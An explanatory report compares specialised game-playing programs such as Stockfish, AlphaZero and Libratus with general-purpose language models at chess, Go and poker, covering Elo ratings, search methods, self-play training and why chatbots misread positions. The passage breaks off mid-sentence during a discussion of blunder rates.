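# Specialised game-playing systems and general-purpose AI models: how far apart they have been, and what the gap shows

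## What is being compared: specialised systems, general-purpose models and the distance between them

Some computer programs play only one game, and the strongest of these beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can play the same games from a text description of the position, but far less well. The gap between the two is relevant to the wider question of how far ability at one kind of task carries over to another.

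On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it while working with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, citing Quanta Magazine.

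That same October, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated three general-purpose models on full games of chess. The best was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 (higher is stronger). The paper's own chess-only model, QUEEN, built around an existing chess network, reached 2697 with roughly a thousandth of the parameters, and the chess network plays even better on its own. The paper tested neither Claude nor OpenAI's unreleased models, so the contrast is between kinds of system, not between two performances of one model. Claude does not look like an exception, though. In mid-November, the leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 after 11 games, well below Gemini 4 Carbon's 2243.

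### The two kinds of player

A specialised system is a program built or trained to play one game or one family of games. The standard example is the chess program Stockfish. It depends on search, which means examining possible continuations before choosing a move, and it uses a neural network to score the positions it reaches. Many other specialised systems became strong through self-play, which means they were trained on games they played against themselves.

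The output of a specialised system is usually narrow. The chess network inside QUEEN, for example, produces only a set of preferences over the legal moves and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. QUEEN itself writes whole paragraphs of English about a position. It still counts as specialised because the classification depends on the purpose of the training, not the form of the output, and Bhaskar and colleagues trained QUEEN's small language model for chess.

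A general-purpose model is one that its developers trained for many tasks and that nobody built to play the game in question. It is usually a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text from enormous quantities of it. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem.

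The boundary is less clear in chess. Language models learn from text that contains many chess games, and developers seldom disclose how much game play they add on purpose. A model still counts as general-purpose if chess was one subject among many in its training, but not if its developers then retrained it to play chess, as happened with QUEEN.

Most of the strong general-purpose models of 2026 are also reasoning models, language models that their developers trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Scientific American similarly describes the model OpenAI used for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as an AI that breaks a hard problem into steps. This working can greatly affect how well a model plays a game. On the *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 is rated 1010 with its reasoning set to high and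 175 with it switched off. Those ratings rest on only 17 and 30 games, but their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

### Three things that people call "general"

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind used the same training method for each game but trained a separate network each time, and the network trained on chess cannot play Go. People often describe AlphaZero as general, which is true of its training method, but each trained version is a specialised system.

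A single network can also play many games with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, played many Atari video games this way. It also captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm, so it partly fits the broadest sense of "general", in which one model does many kinds of task.

Gemini 3 Pro belongs to that last group. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) entered it in chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and persuasion. The study accessed the model through the public interface that any customer might use for translation or programming, and gave it no extra training or tools.

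A model is general-purpose only if it can do many kinds of task. Confusing general-purpose models with general methods leads to bad arguments. AlphaZero's record at three board games is no evidence that one model can do everything, since AlphaZero used a separate network for each game. A chatbot's poor chess also does not show that general methods fail at games, because AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess with a general method.

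### How large the gap is

Games became test beds for AI because their rules are fixed, their results are clear, and human experts provide a standard of comparison. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that opponents in a game get harder as models improve, an advantage that has become more important. A fixed set of exam questions stops separating models once most models answer nearly all of them correctly, and the questions may leak into the training data.

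The usual unit for the size of a gap is the Elo point. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a player A with rating Ra against a player B with rating Rb:

expected score of A = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

If A is the stronger player by 100 points, the exponent is -100/400, or -0.25. Ten to the power of -0.25 is about 0.56, so A's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 400 points makes the exponent -1 and the expected score 1/1.1, or 91%. At 800 points the exponent is -2 and the expected score is 1/1.01, or 99%. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by ten. The 496-point gap between QUEEN and Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the stronger player an expected score of 94.6%.

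An expected score differs from the share of games won. A player who takes 64 points from 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 40, drawn 48 and lost 12.

The formula also explains why large gaps are hard to measure directly. With a gap of 800 rating points, the weaker player can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. A 32-game match will therefore usually end 32–0, whether the gap is 800 points or 1,200. C1-4B, a small chess-trained language model in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues, lost all 32 of its games, which shows that it was much weaker than its opponents but not how much weaker.

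Only the differences between ratings on a list are meaningful, because adding 500 to every rating would leave the list's predictions unchanged. Tying a new list to an existing one therefore requires anchors, which are opponents whose ratings are already known. Bhaskar and colleagues used eight chess programs with ratings from 1978 to 2865 on the scale of Lichess, a popular chess website. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their weakest model to 0 for their main list, where Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1325. The same model is rated 1963 on the *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* leaderboard, which has its own anchors. Subtracting a rating on one list from a rating on another is therefore a mistake.

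Ratings also depend on the harness, the software that shows a model the game, reads its moves and handles illegal ones. The *Game Arena* chess harness gives the model the position and all the moves so far as text, but no list of legal moves. If the model answers with an illegal move, it can retry up to three times, and it loses the game if all three retries fail. A harness that listed the legal moves would prevent many of these failures, and could change a model's rating even though its understanding of chess was the same.

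Some games need a unit other than Elo points. For poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report winnings per 100 hands, counted in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets). This figure measures a gap, but it cannot be compared directly with a gap in Elo points.

### Ceiling and parity

The upper end of the gap is often the ceiling, which is the strongest play any machine has yet shown at a game. In chess, programs such as Stockfish set the ceiling when they have ample time to search, and it is far above any human's play. A ceiling that is still below the play of the best humans is a sub-superhuman ceiling. Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, may be an example, because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe the play of Cicero, a Diplomacy program, as human-level, whereas they call AlphaZero's play superhuman.

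Parity is the point at which a general-purpose model scores about 50% against the specialised system under stated conditions. Whether a model reaches it can depend on those conditions. In the ratings that Bhaskar and colleagues give, Stockfish is rated 2085 when it may examine only 100 positions per move. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2071, which gives it an expected score of 48%, close to parity. When Stockfish may examine 3,000 positions, its rating rises to 2838 and GPT-5.6 Sol's expected score falls to about 1%. Even 3,000 positions is a small number for Stockfish, and the same researchers let it examine a million when they wanted to judge a single move reliably.

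Even if true, a report that a chatbot "drew level with Stockfish" is almost uninformative unless it gives the search allowance, the harness and the number of games, and states whether the model had access to tools.

### How long the gap lasts

A gap can also be measured in years, in two ways. Time to parity is the number of years from when a specialised system reached a level of play to when a general-purpose model reached it. Years behind is the number of years since specialised systems first played at the level general-purpose models have now.

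The difference is easier to see with an invented game. Suppose it is 2026, all ratings are on one scale, and the ceiling has been 3000 since 2020.

| Level | Specialised system reached it | General-purpose model reached it | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1995 | 2023 | 28 years |
| 2000 | 2005 | 2026 | 21 years |
| 2500 | 2010 | not yet | at least 16 years |
| 3000 | 2020 | not yet | at least 6 years |

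General-purpose models reached level 2000 in 2026. Specialised systems first reached it in 2005, so general-purpose models are now 21 years behind. The time to parity for level 2000 is also 21 years, because the two measures are always equal in the year general-purpose models reach a level. After that, the time to parity for that level stays fixed, while the number of years behind can change. If general-purpose models make no progress until 2028, they will be 23 years behind, but the time to parity for level 2000 will still be 21 years.

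The waits in the last two rows of the table are still going on, so their figures are minimums. "At least 6 years" is short only because specialised systems reached 3000 recently. Averaging the four rows, or reading them as a steady fall from 28 to 6 years, would treat unfinished waits as finished. The fall from 28 to 21 years is genuine, since both of those waits are over.

A gap in points also need not convert to years at a fixed rate. In the invented game, specialised systems took five years to climb from 2000 to 2500 and ten to climb from 2500 to 3000, so 500 points near the ceiling represent twice as many years as 500 points lower down. If a general-purpose model improved by a constant number of points a year, its lag in years would seem to shrink quickly over one stretch and slowly over another, only because the specialised systems had improved at different rates.

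## How specialised systems reach their level

Specialised systems became superhuman at chess two decades before Go and poker, partly because the three games required different methods. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion by examining more than a hundred million positions a second. That approach never worked in Go, and a DeepMind program beat a top professional in 2016 only after DeepMind combined search with neural networks. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so the program that beat leading professionals in 2017 used a method designed for hidden information.

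### Chess: alpha-beta search with an evaluation function

A chess program that uses minimax looks ahead by building a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for every legal move. An evaluation function scores each position at the ends of the tree, positive if White is better and negative if Black is. The program then works back to the root, assuming that White always picks the branch with the highest score and Black the branch with the lowest.

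The difficulty is the size of the tree. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves (Silver, Huang et al., 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*), so looking *d* moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, means scoring about 35^d positions.

Alpha-beta pruning cuts this number without changing the answer. Suppose the program has worked out that move A gives White an even game whatever Black does. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines wins White's queen. Black can already make B worse than A, so the program skips the other replies to B. If it tries the best move first in every position, the total for an even *d* falls to 2 × 35^(d/2) − 1.

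| Moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that Stockfish searched 60 million positions a second. At that speed, looking eight moves ahead would take more than ten hours without pruning and a twentieth of a second with perfect pruning. Perfect pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same amount of work.

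No program achieves the perfect case, since it would have to know the best moves before searching for them. Stockfish approaches it by searching to a shallow depth first and using the result to order the moves for a deeper search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists many further shortcuts, some of which can go wrong. In one, the program lets the opponent move twice in a row. If it still stands well, it assumes the position is good and stops looking. The assumption fails in the rare positions where a player would prefer not to move.

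IBM's Deep Blue was the first program to defeat a reigning world chess champion in a match. It beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, a year after losing to him 4–2. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), in *Deep Blue*, describe the machine as having 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips, and averaging 126 million positions a second during the 1997 match. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, all chosen by people.

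Stockfish's evaluation function was also written by hand until 2020. Its developers listed what chess players care about, such as material, the mobility of the pieces, pawn structure and the safety of the king, gave each a weight, and used the weighted sum as the evaluation. If an extra pawn counts +1.0 and an exposed king −0.6, White's total is +0.4. Such a sum is accurate only in quiet positions. When White's queen has just taken a knight and Black is about to take the queen, counting the pieces makes no sense, so Stockfish plays out the pending captures first.

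On 6 August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that does the same job. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained it on evaluations of millions of positions from searches of moderate depth, so a single evaluation reflects some of what a search would have found. The network is fast because a chess move changes only a few of its inputs, and the program updates the previous calculation instead of starting again.

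Even so, the network roughly halved the search speed, to a little over 50 million positions a second, according to SamCopeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Stockfish still played better overall because it judged each position more accurately. The initial gain was 80 Elo points or more, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. According to *SF wiki exploration*, the handmade evaluation function eventually fell about 250 Elo points behind, and the developers deleted it in August 2023. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search.

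Progress did not slow once chess programs had passed humans. Stockfish's developers said that version 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 rating points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top program of 2016. That is a gain of about 80 points a year, made well over a decade after the best humans had stopped being serious opponents.

### Go: self-play with Monte Carlo tree search

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead with perfect pruning means examining about 125,000 positions, compared with 2,449 in chess. The evaluation function was an even bigger obstacle. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, says that handmade programs failed because Go is subtle, and that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked.

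Silver and colleagues at DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. The network predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. The resulting network beat the version trained only on human games more than 80% of the time.

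Finally, they trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. They solved this by generating 30 million new positions through self-play, each from a different game.

AlphaGo used both networks inside Monte Carlo tree search, which explores some branches more deeply than others. The search runs many simulations, each of which follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position not yet evaluated. The program evaluates that position, adds it to the tree and updates the average value of each move that led there.

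The important part is how a simulation chooses its path. In AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, it takes the move *a* from position *s* with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(s,a) is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken the move, and the constant *c* controls how much the search explores.

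Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to the moves from a position. Move A has Q = 0.10, P = 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or 0.16. Move B has Q = 0, P = 0.2 and 9 visits, so its total is 0 + 0.2 × 10/10, or 0.20. The next simulation tries B, even though A has done better so far, because B has had so few visits. If three more visits leave B's average at 0, its total drops to just under 0.16 and the search goes back to A. If B turns out well, its Q rises and the search keeps visiting it.

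After 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero has a visit count for each possible move, and these counts are usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, turned this difference into a way of learning without human games:

1. The program starts with random weights and plays games against itself, with a full search before each move.
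2. For every position it stores the share of visits each move received, π, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities, p, come closer to π and its predicted result, v, comes closer to z.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

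The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third discourages very large weights, θ (here *c* is a different constant). If the network gave a move a probability of 0.2 and half the simulations went to it, training pushes the 0.2 towards 0.5. The next search then starts from the improved probabilities and can find even better moves.

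Self-play needs some randomness, or the program would keep seeing the same few games. AlphaGo Zero therefore chose the first 30 moves of each game at random, with probabilities proportional to how often its search had visited each move. It also added noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of the search tree. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network before it could generate training data.

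The researchers compared the main versions in one tournament, with five seconds a move:

| Version | Learned from human games | Hardware | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 3,739 |
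| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4 TPUs | 60–0 against top professionals online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | 4 TPUs | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |

GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks. The amount of hardware fell sharply as playing strength rose. The version that played Fan Hui also needed 1,202 ordinary processors.

AlphaGo Zero reached its rating of 5,185 after 40 days and 29 million games of self-play. A smaller version, trained for three days on 4.9 million games, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. AlphaGo Zero learned only late in training to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons. Researchers have since found strategies that exploit blind spots in superhuman Go programs, so a very high rating does not mean that a program plays well in every position.

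### Poker: counterfactual regret minimisation

Neither kind of search carries over directly to poker. A chess position has the same value however the players reached it, but the value of a poker hand depends on what the opponent believes about it. Those beliefs depend on how the player would have bet with other cards. A player who bets only with strong hands reveals them by betting, so good play has to be partly random. The system has to find the right probabilities.

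Regret matching is a simple way to find them. After each round, the program works out how much better each alternative would have done than the move it played, and adds the difference to a running total, R(a), for that alternative. It then chooses its next move with probabilities proportional to the positive totals:

probability of a = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

The sum in the denominator covers all moves *b*. If no total is positive, the program picks every move with equal probability.

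Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The program plays rock and the opponent plays paper, so the program scores −1.

| Move | What it would have earned | Regret | Probability next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | +1 | 2 | 2/3 |

If the program now plays scissors and the opponent plays rock, the regrets for that round are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, which makes the next probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. When two copies of the program play each other, their current probabilities may keep cycling, but their averages over all rounds approach one third for each move, a strategy no opponent can exploit.

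A hand of poker contains many decisions. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich and colleagues (2007) extended the idea by keeping a separate regret total for every situation a player can tell apart, such as holding an ace and a king after a particular sequence of bets. They weighted each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation if the player did everything possible to reach it. This weighting gives the method its name, counterfactual regret minimisation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that cannot lose in the long run if the players alternate seats.

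Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount they have, contains about 10^161 decision points, far too many to list. Libratus, the program described in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), began by solving a simplified game before the match, treating similar hands and similar bet sizes as the same. During a hand, it computed a new and more detailed strategy for the rest of it that took account of the opponent's exact bets. Overnight, it worked out responses to the bet sizes that had exposed the largest gaps in the simplified game.

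In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in this form of poker. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. A margin that large over so many hands is unlikely to be due to luck.

Pluribus, by the same two researchers, played six-player poker in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed to avoid losing, so only experiment could show whether the method would work. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report that Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. The standard error was 2.5, so this result is less certain than the one for Libratus.

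Pluribus needed little computing power. It computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent, and it played on two processors, while Libratus had used about 100 during its match. This was partly because Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead, as chess programs do, instead of to the end of the hand. At the point where it stopped looking ahead, it assumed that each opponent could choose among four ways of continuing: Pluribus's own basic strategy, or versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising.

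### Making the methods wider

Each of these programs played one game. Between 2017 and 2023, DeepMind built a series of systems that each played more than one, and each can be compared with the best specialised system of its time.

AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi by removing the parts that depended on Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each board to get eight training positions from one, which is valid in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero dropped this step. It also predicted an expected score rather than a probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can be drawn. Silver and colleagues used almost identical settings for all three games, with 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

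AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, with three hours per game and 15 seconds added per move. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 57%, or a lead of about 50 Elo points. Silver and colleagues report that in an earlier 100-game match at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That corresponds to a lead of about 100 points.

AlphaZero won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 world champion program, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps. That version was weaker than the AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

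Playing several games did not make AlphaZero weaker than the chess and shogi programs of the time, but in Go it was not compared with the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero. Its lead in chess was small by the standards of the field: at 80 Elo points a year, Stockfish would have made up the 50-point difference in under eight months. Stockfish's later success came partly from adopting a neural network of its own.

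AlphaZero still needed the exact rules to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a neural network for all three tasks within its search. One part of the network turns the board or screen into an internal list of numbers. A second part updates those numbers after each imagined move, and a third uses them to predict good moves and the likely result. Training only requires these predictions to be right over five imagined moves in a row, so the numbers don't have to describe a real board.

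MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, its search remained as good as one using the true rules even at ten seconds a move, a hundred times as long as in training.

Schrittwieser and colleagues then trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where programs that plan ahead had always done badly. It beat R2D2, the best earlier system, in 42 of them. Its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2. Search mattered less here than in Go, and its benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations a move. MuZero, too, needed a separately trained network for each game, and its method did not cover games with hidden information such as poker.

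*Student of Games* (Schmid and colleagues, 2023) combined AlphaZero's self-play and neural networks with counterfactual regret minimisation. It applied one algorithm to chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose position is hidden for most of the game.

This time breadth did reduce strength. Student of Games beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by 0.7 big blinds per 100 hands, whereas ReBeL, which Facebook's researchers had tested mainly on poker, had beaten it by 4.5. In Go, Student of Games lost nearly all its games against AlphaZero. A likely reason is that its search has to allow for hidden information even in games that have none. It beat the best existing program only in Scotland Yard, a game few people had worked on.

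Gato used a single network for all its tasks, unlike AlphaZero and its successors. Reed and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter network on 604 tasks, mostly by having it imitate recordings of specialised systems (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44. Gato's lower score therefore came from sharing the network and its training among many tasks, and Reed and colleagues expected a larger network to narrow the gap. The Atari-only network also learned by imitating other players, and it beat the average human only in games where its training data contained play above that level.

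### What a chatbot normally lacks

The strongest of these systems had an exact simulator, huge amounts of practice at one game, and a way to search possible moves during play. A chatbot given a chess position as text usually has none of these.

A simulator ensures that a program considers only positions that could occur. AlphaZero's simulator computed where every piece would stand after each hypothetical move. MuZero is a partial exception because it looked ahead without the rules. But it learned to do so in games where outside software enforced them, and that software still supplied the legal moves in the current position. In the chess games that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, the general-purpose models received no list of legal moves. They had to work out the consequences of each move in their own text, where one misplaced piece can spoil the rest of the analysis.

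AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. A general-purpose model may have been trained on the records of a great many games, but those records include only the moves people played, not the alternatives they rejected.

Silver and colleagues tested how much self-play matters in Go by training a second network, identical in design to AlphaGo Zero's, on human expert games. This network became better than the self-taught one at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

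The same researchers measured the value of search by switching it off. When AlphaGo Zero's network simply played the move it gave the highest probability, it had a rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui. With search it reached 5,185, a gain of 2,130 points.

Bhaskar and colleagues note that the chess network inside QUEEN plays at a near-superhuman level without searching during play. This does not show that search is unnecessary for reaching that level, because the AlphaZero method trains a network to reproduce the results of earlier searches.

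## How general-purpose models play, and where they fail

A general-purpose model plays chess the way it does everything else, by receiving text and continuing it. It plays weakly mainly because it loses track of the position, examines few lines of play, and was trained mostly to predict text, regardless of who won the game.

### The path of one move

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a prompt from a late endgame in which the model has the black pieces. It opens with the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a standard one-line code:

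8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54

Slashes separate the eight rows of the board, starting at Black's end. Digits count empty squares and letters stand for pieces, lower-case for Black and capitals for White. So "1p3r2" is an empty square, a black pawn, three empty squares, a black rook and two more empty squares. The "b" means Black is to move. The prompt also lists all 107 moves the two players have made, followed by an instruction to work step by step and then give the strongest legal move on a line in a fixed format. The researchers supplied the position in both forms because some early models had trouble with FEN but could follow a list of moves.

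Software called a tokeniser cuts this text into tokens, the short strings that a language model handles as units. Tokens may not line up with squares. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) found that the ordinary tokenisers of two language models merged the symbols for neighbouring pieces, such as a pawn and a king, into one token. From the tokens, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model writes both its working and its move this way, and no separate program keeps a board up to date as it writes.

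Black can give checkmate in this position by moving the rook from f5 to h5. To find the move from the text, a model has to turn "1p3r2" into a rook on f5, notice that g5 is empty, and check the five squares next to the white king on h3. The black king on f3 covers three of them, and the rook on h5 would cover h4. The rook would also attack the king if it stepped back to h2, although that square looks safe because the king on h3 stands between it and the rook.

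The harness reads the move from the answer line and ignores small slips, such as a missing checkmate sign. If the move is legal, the harness plays it. Otherwise it adds a line with a notice that the move was illegal and a request for another, without giving the reason. The next turn's prompt contains the updated position and moves but none of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has to work out any plan again.

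A network that only continues text could still form something like a board internally. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Junkin and Nathanson cite work by Hazineh and colleagues (2023) on the board game Othello and by Karvonen (2024) on chess. Both studied transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Both studies indicated that these transformers, trained only on lists of moves, had encoded the board internally.

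Learning to predict moves can therefore produce a representation of the position. But those small networks trained on only one kind of game, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot's internal board is accurate, or that it stays accurate from the first move to the last.

### Losing track of the position

Illegal moves are the most visible sign that a model has misread the board. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often their harness had to ask for another answer:

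| Model | Retries per game |
|---|---|
| Best Gemini model | under 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | usually well below 1 |
| Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, o3 | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | more than 5, often more than 10 |

Ten retries in a 40-move game would be one for every four moves. The count includes answers in the wrong format, so the number of illegal moves is somewhat lower. The study came out in September 2026, but its models date from February, and newer ones may do better.

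In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. The researchers suggest that the models had partly memorised standard openings. When no opening was set, all the models favoured the Sicilian Defence. The pattern of retries changed little when games started from 20 other common positions. This is a weak test of memorisation, though, because the 20 positions were the most popular on Lichess and the training data probably contained many games that began with them.

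Every prompt states the current position in full, so forgetting earlier moves can't fully explain the models' errors. The models must also fail to read the position or to apply the rules to it. One common error was leaving the king in check. To avoid this, a model has to follow lines of attack across the board, and the characters for squares along a diagonal are far apart in the FEN string.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tested position tracking directly. They gave six small language models (3 to 8 billion parameters) a position and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position in FEN notation. Every model scored 0%. Part of the failure may be due to the notation, since Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, note that tokenisation makes FEN hard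 for language models to read.

Tracking the board matters even more when a model looks ahead, because no prompt describes the positions it imagines. If a model updated the board correctly after 95% of moves and never repaired a mistake, its picture of the board would be right 77% of the time after five moves and 46% after fifteen. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests this with separate sets of questions for sequences of 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15 moves. The language models tested had persistent weaknesses in all five of the benchmark's categories, which range from basic rules to choosing the right commentary on a position.

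Help with the rules is not enough to produce good play. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness in which a model can ask for the current board and a list of legal moves before it chooses. In the first round of tests, its opponent picks legal moves at random. GPT-4o, a model without special training in reasoning, played 30 games and forfeited none through invalid answers, but it rarely forced checkmate. It won one game, lost two and drew 27, mostly because the games reached the limit of 100 moves a side.

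### Search in words

A reasoning model can partly make up for its lack of search by writing out its analysis. It names a candidate move, works out the likely reply, judges the resulting position, and goes back to try another. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) describes this kind of reasoning as a self-guided search.

GPT-5 searches chess positions far more slowly than Stockfish. When Tang and colleagues gave it 900 chess puzzles, each with a single best move, it wrote an average of 12,193 tokens per puzzle. If each position it considered took only ten tokens, it would have covered about 1,200 positions per puzzle. Stockfish searches 60 million positions a second, so it would cover that many in about 0.02 milliseconds.

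Stockfish can play decently while searching only 100 positions a move, but it evaluates positions well and never loses track of where the pieces are. A language model's written search is limited by how accurately the model tracks the pieces and evaluates positions.

Even so, the writing helps a great deal. Tang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GPT-5 Chat, a version that wrote only 925 tokens per problem. The prompts listed the pieces and all the legal moves, which made the board much easier to read.

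| Puzzle level | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 95% | 52% |
| Intermediate | 84% | 39% |
| Advanced | 54% | 27% |
| Expert | 31% | 18% |

The two versions may differ in more than the length of their working. Longer working also doesn't guarantee success. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced nearly 10,000 tokens per puzzle and solved 7% of them, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 75% with about 3,200.

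Kolasani and colleagues had models play full games of chess against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the 29 other models won 0.7%. Much of this difference came from how well the models followed instructions, so the win rates exaggerate the effect of reasoning on chess ability. The models without reasoning forfeited 72% of their games by failing to give a valid answer within the allowed attempts, compared with 24% for the reasoning models.

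Running one model at two levels of effort is a cleaner test. With OpenAI's o4-mini, raising the reasoning setting from low to medium cut the share of moves that were blunders from 11.2% to 4.2%. The share that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. Kolasani and colleagues define a blunder by its effect on the chance of winning, using Lichess's formula

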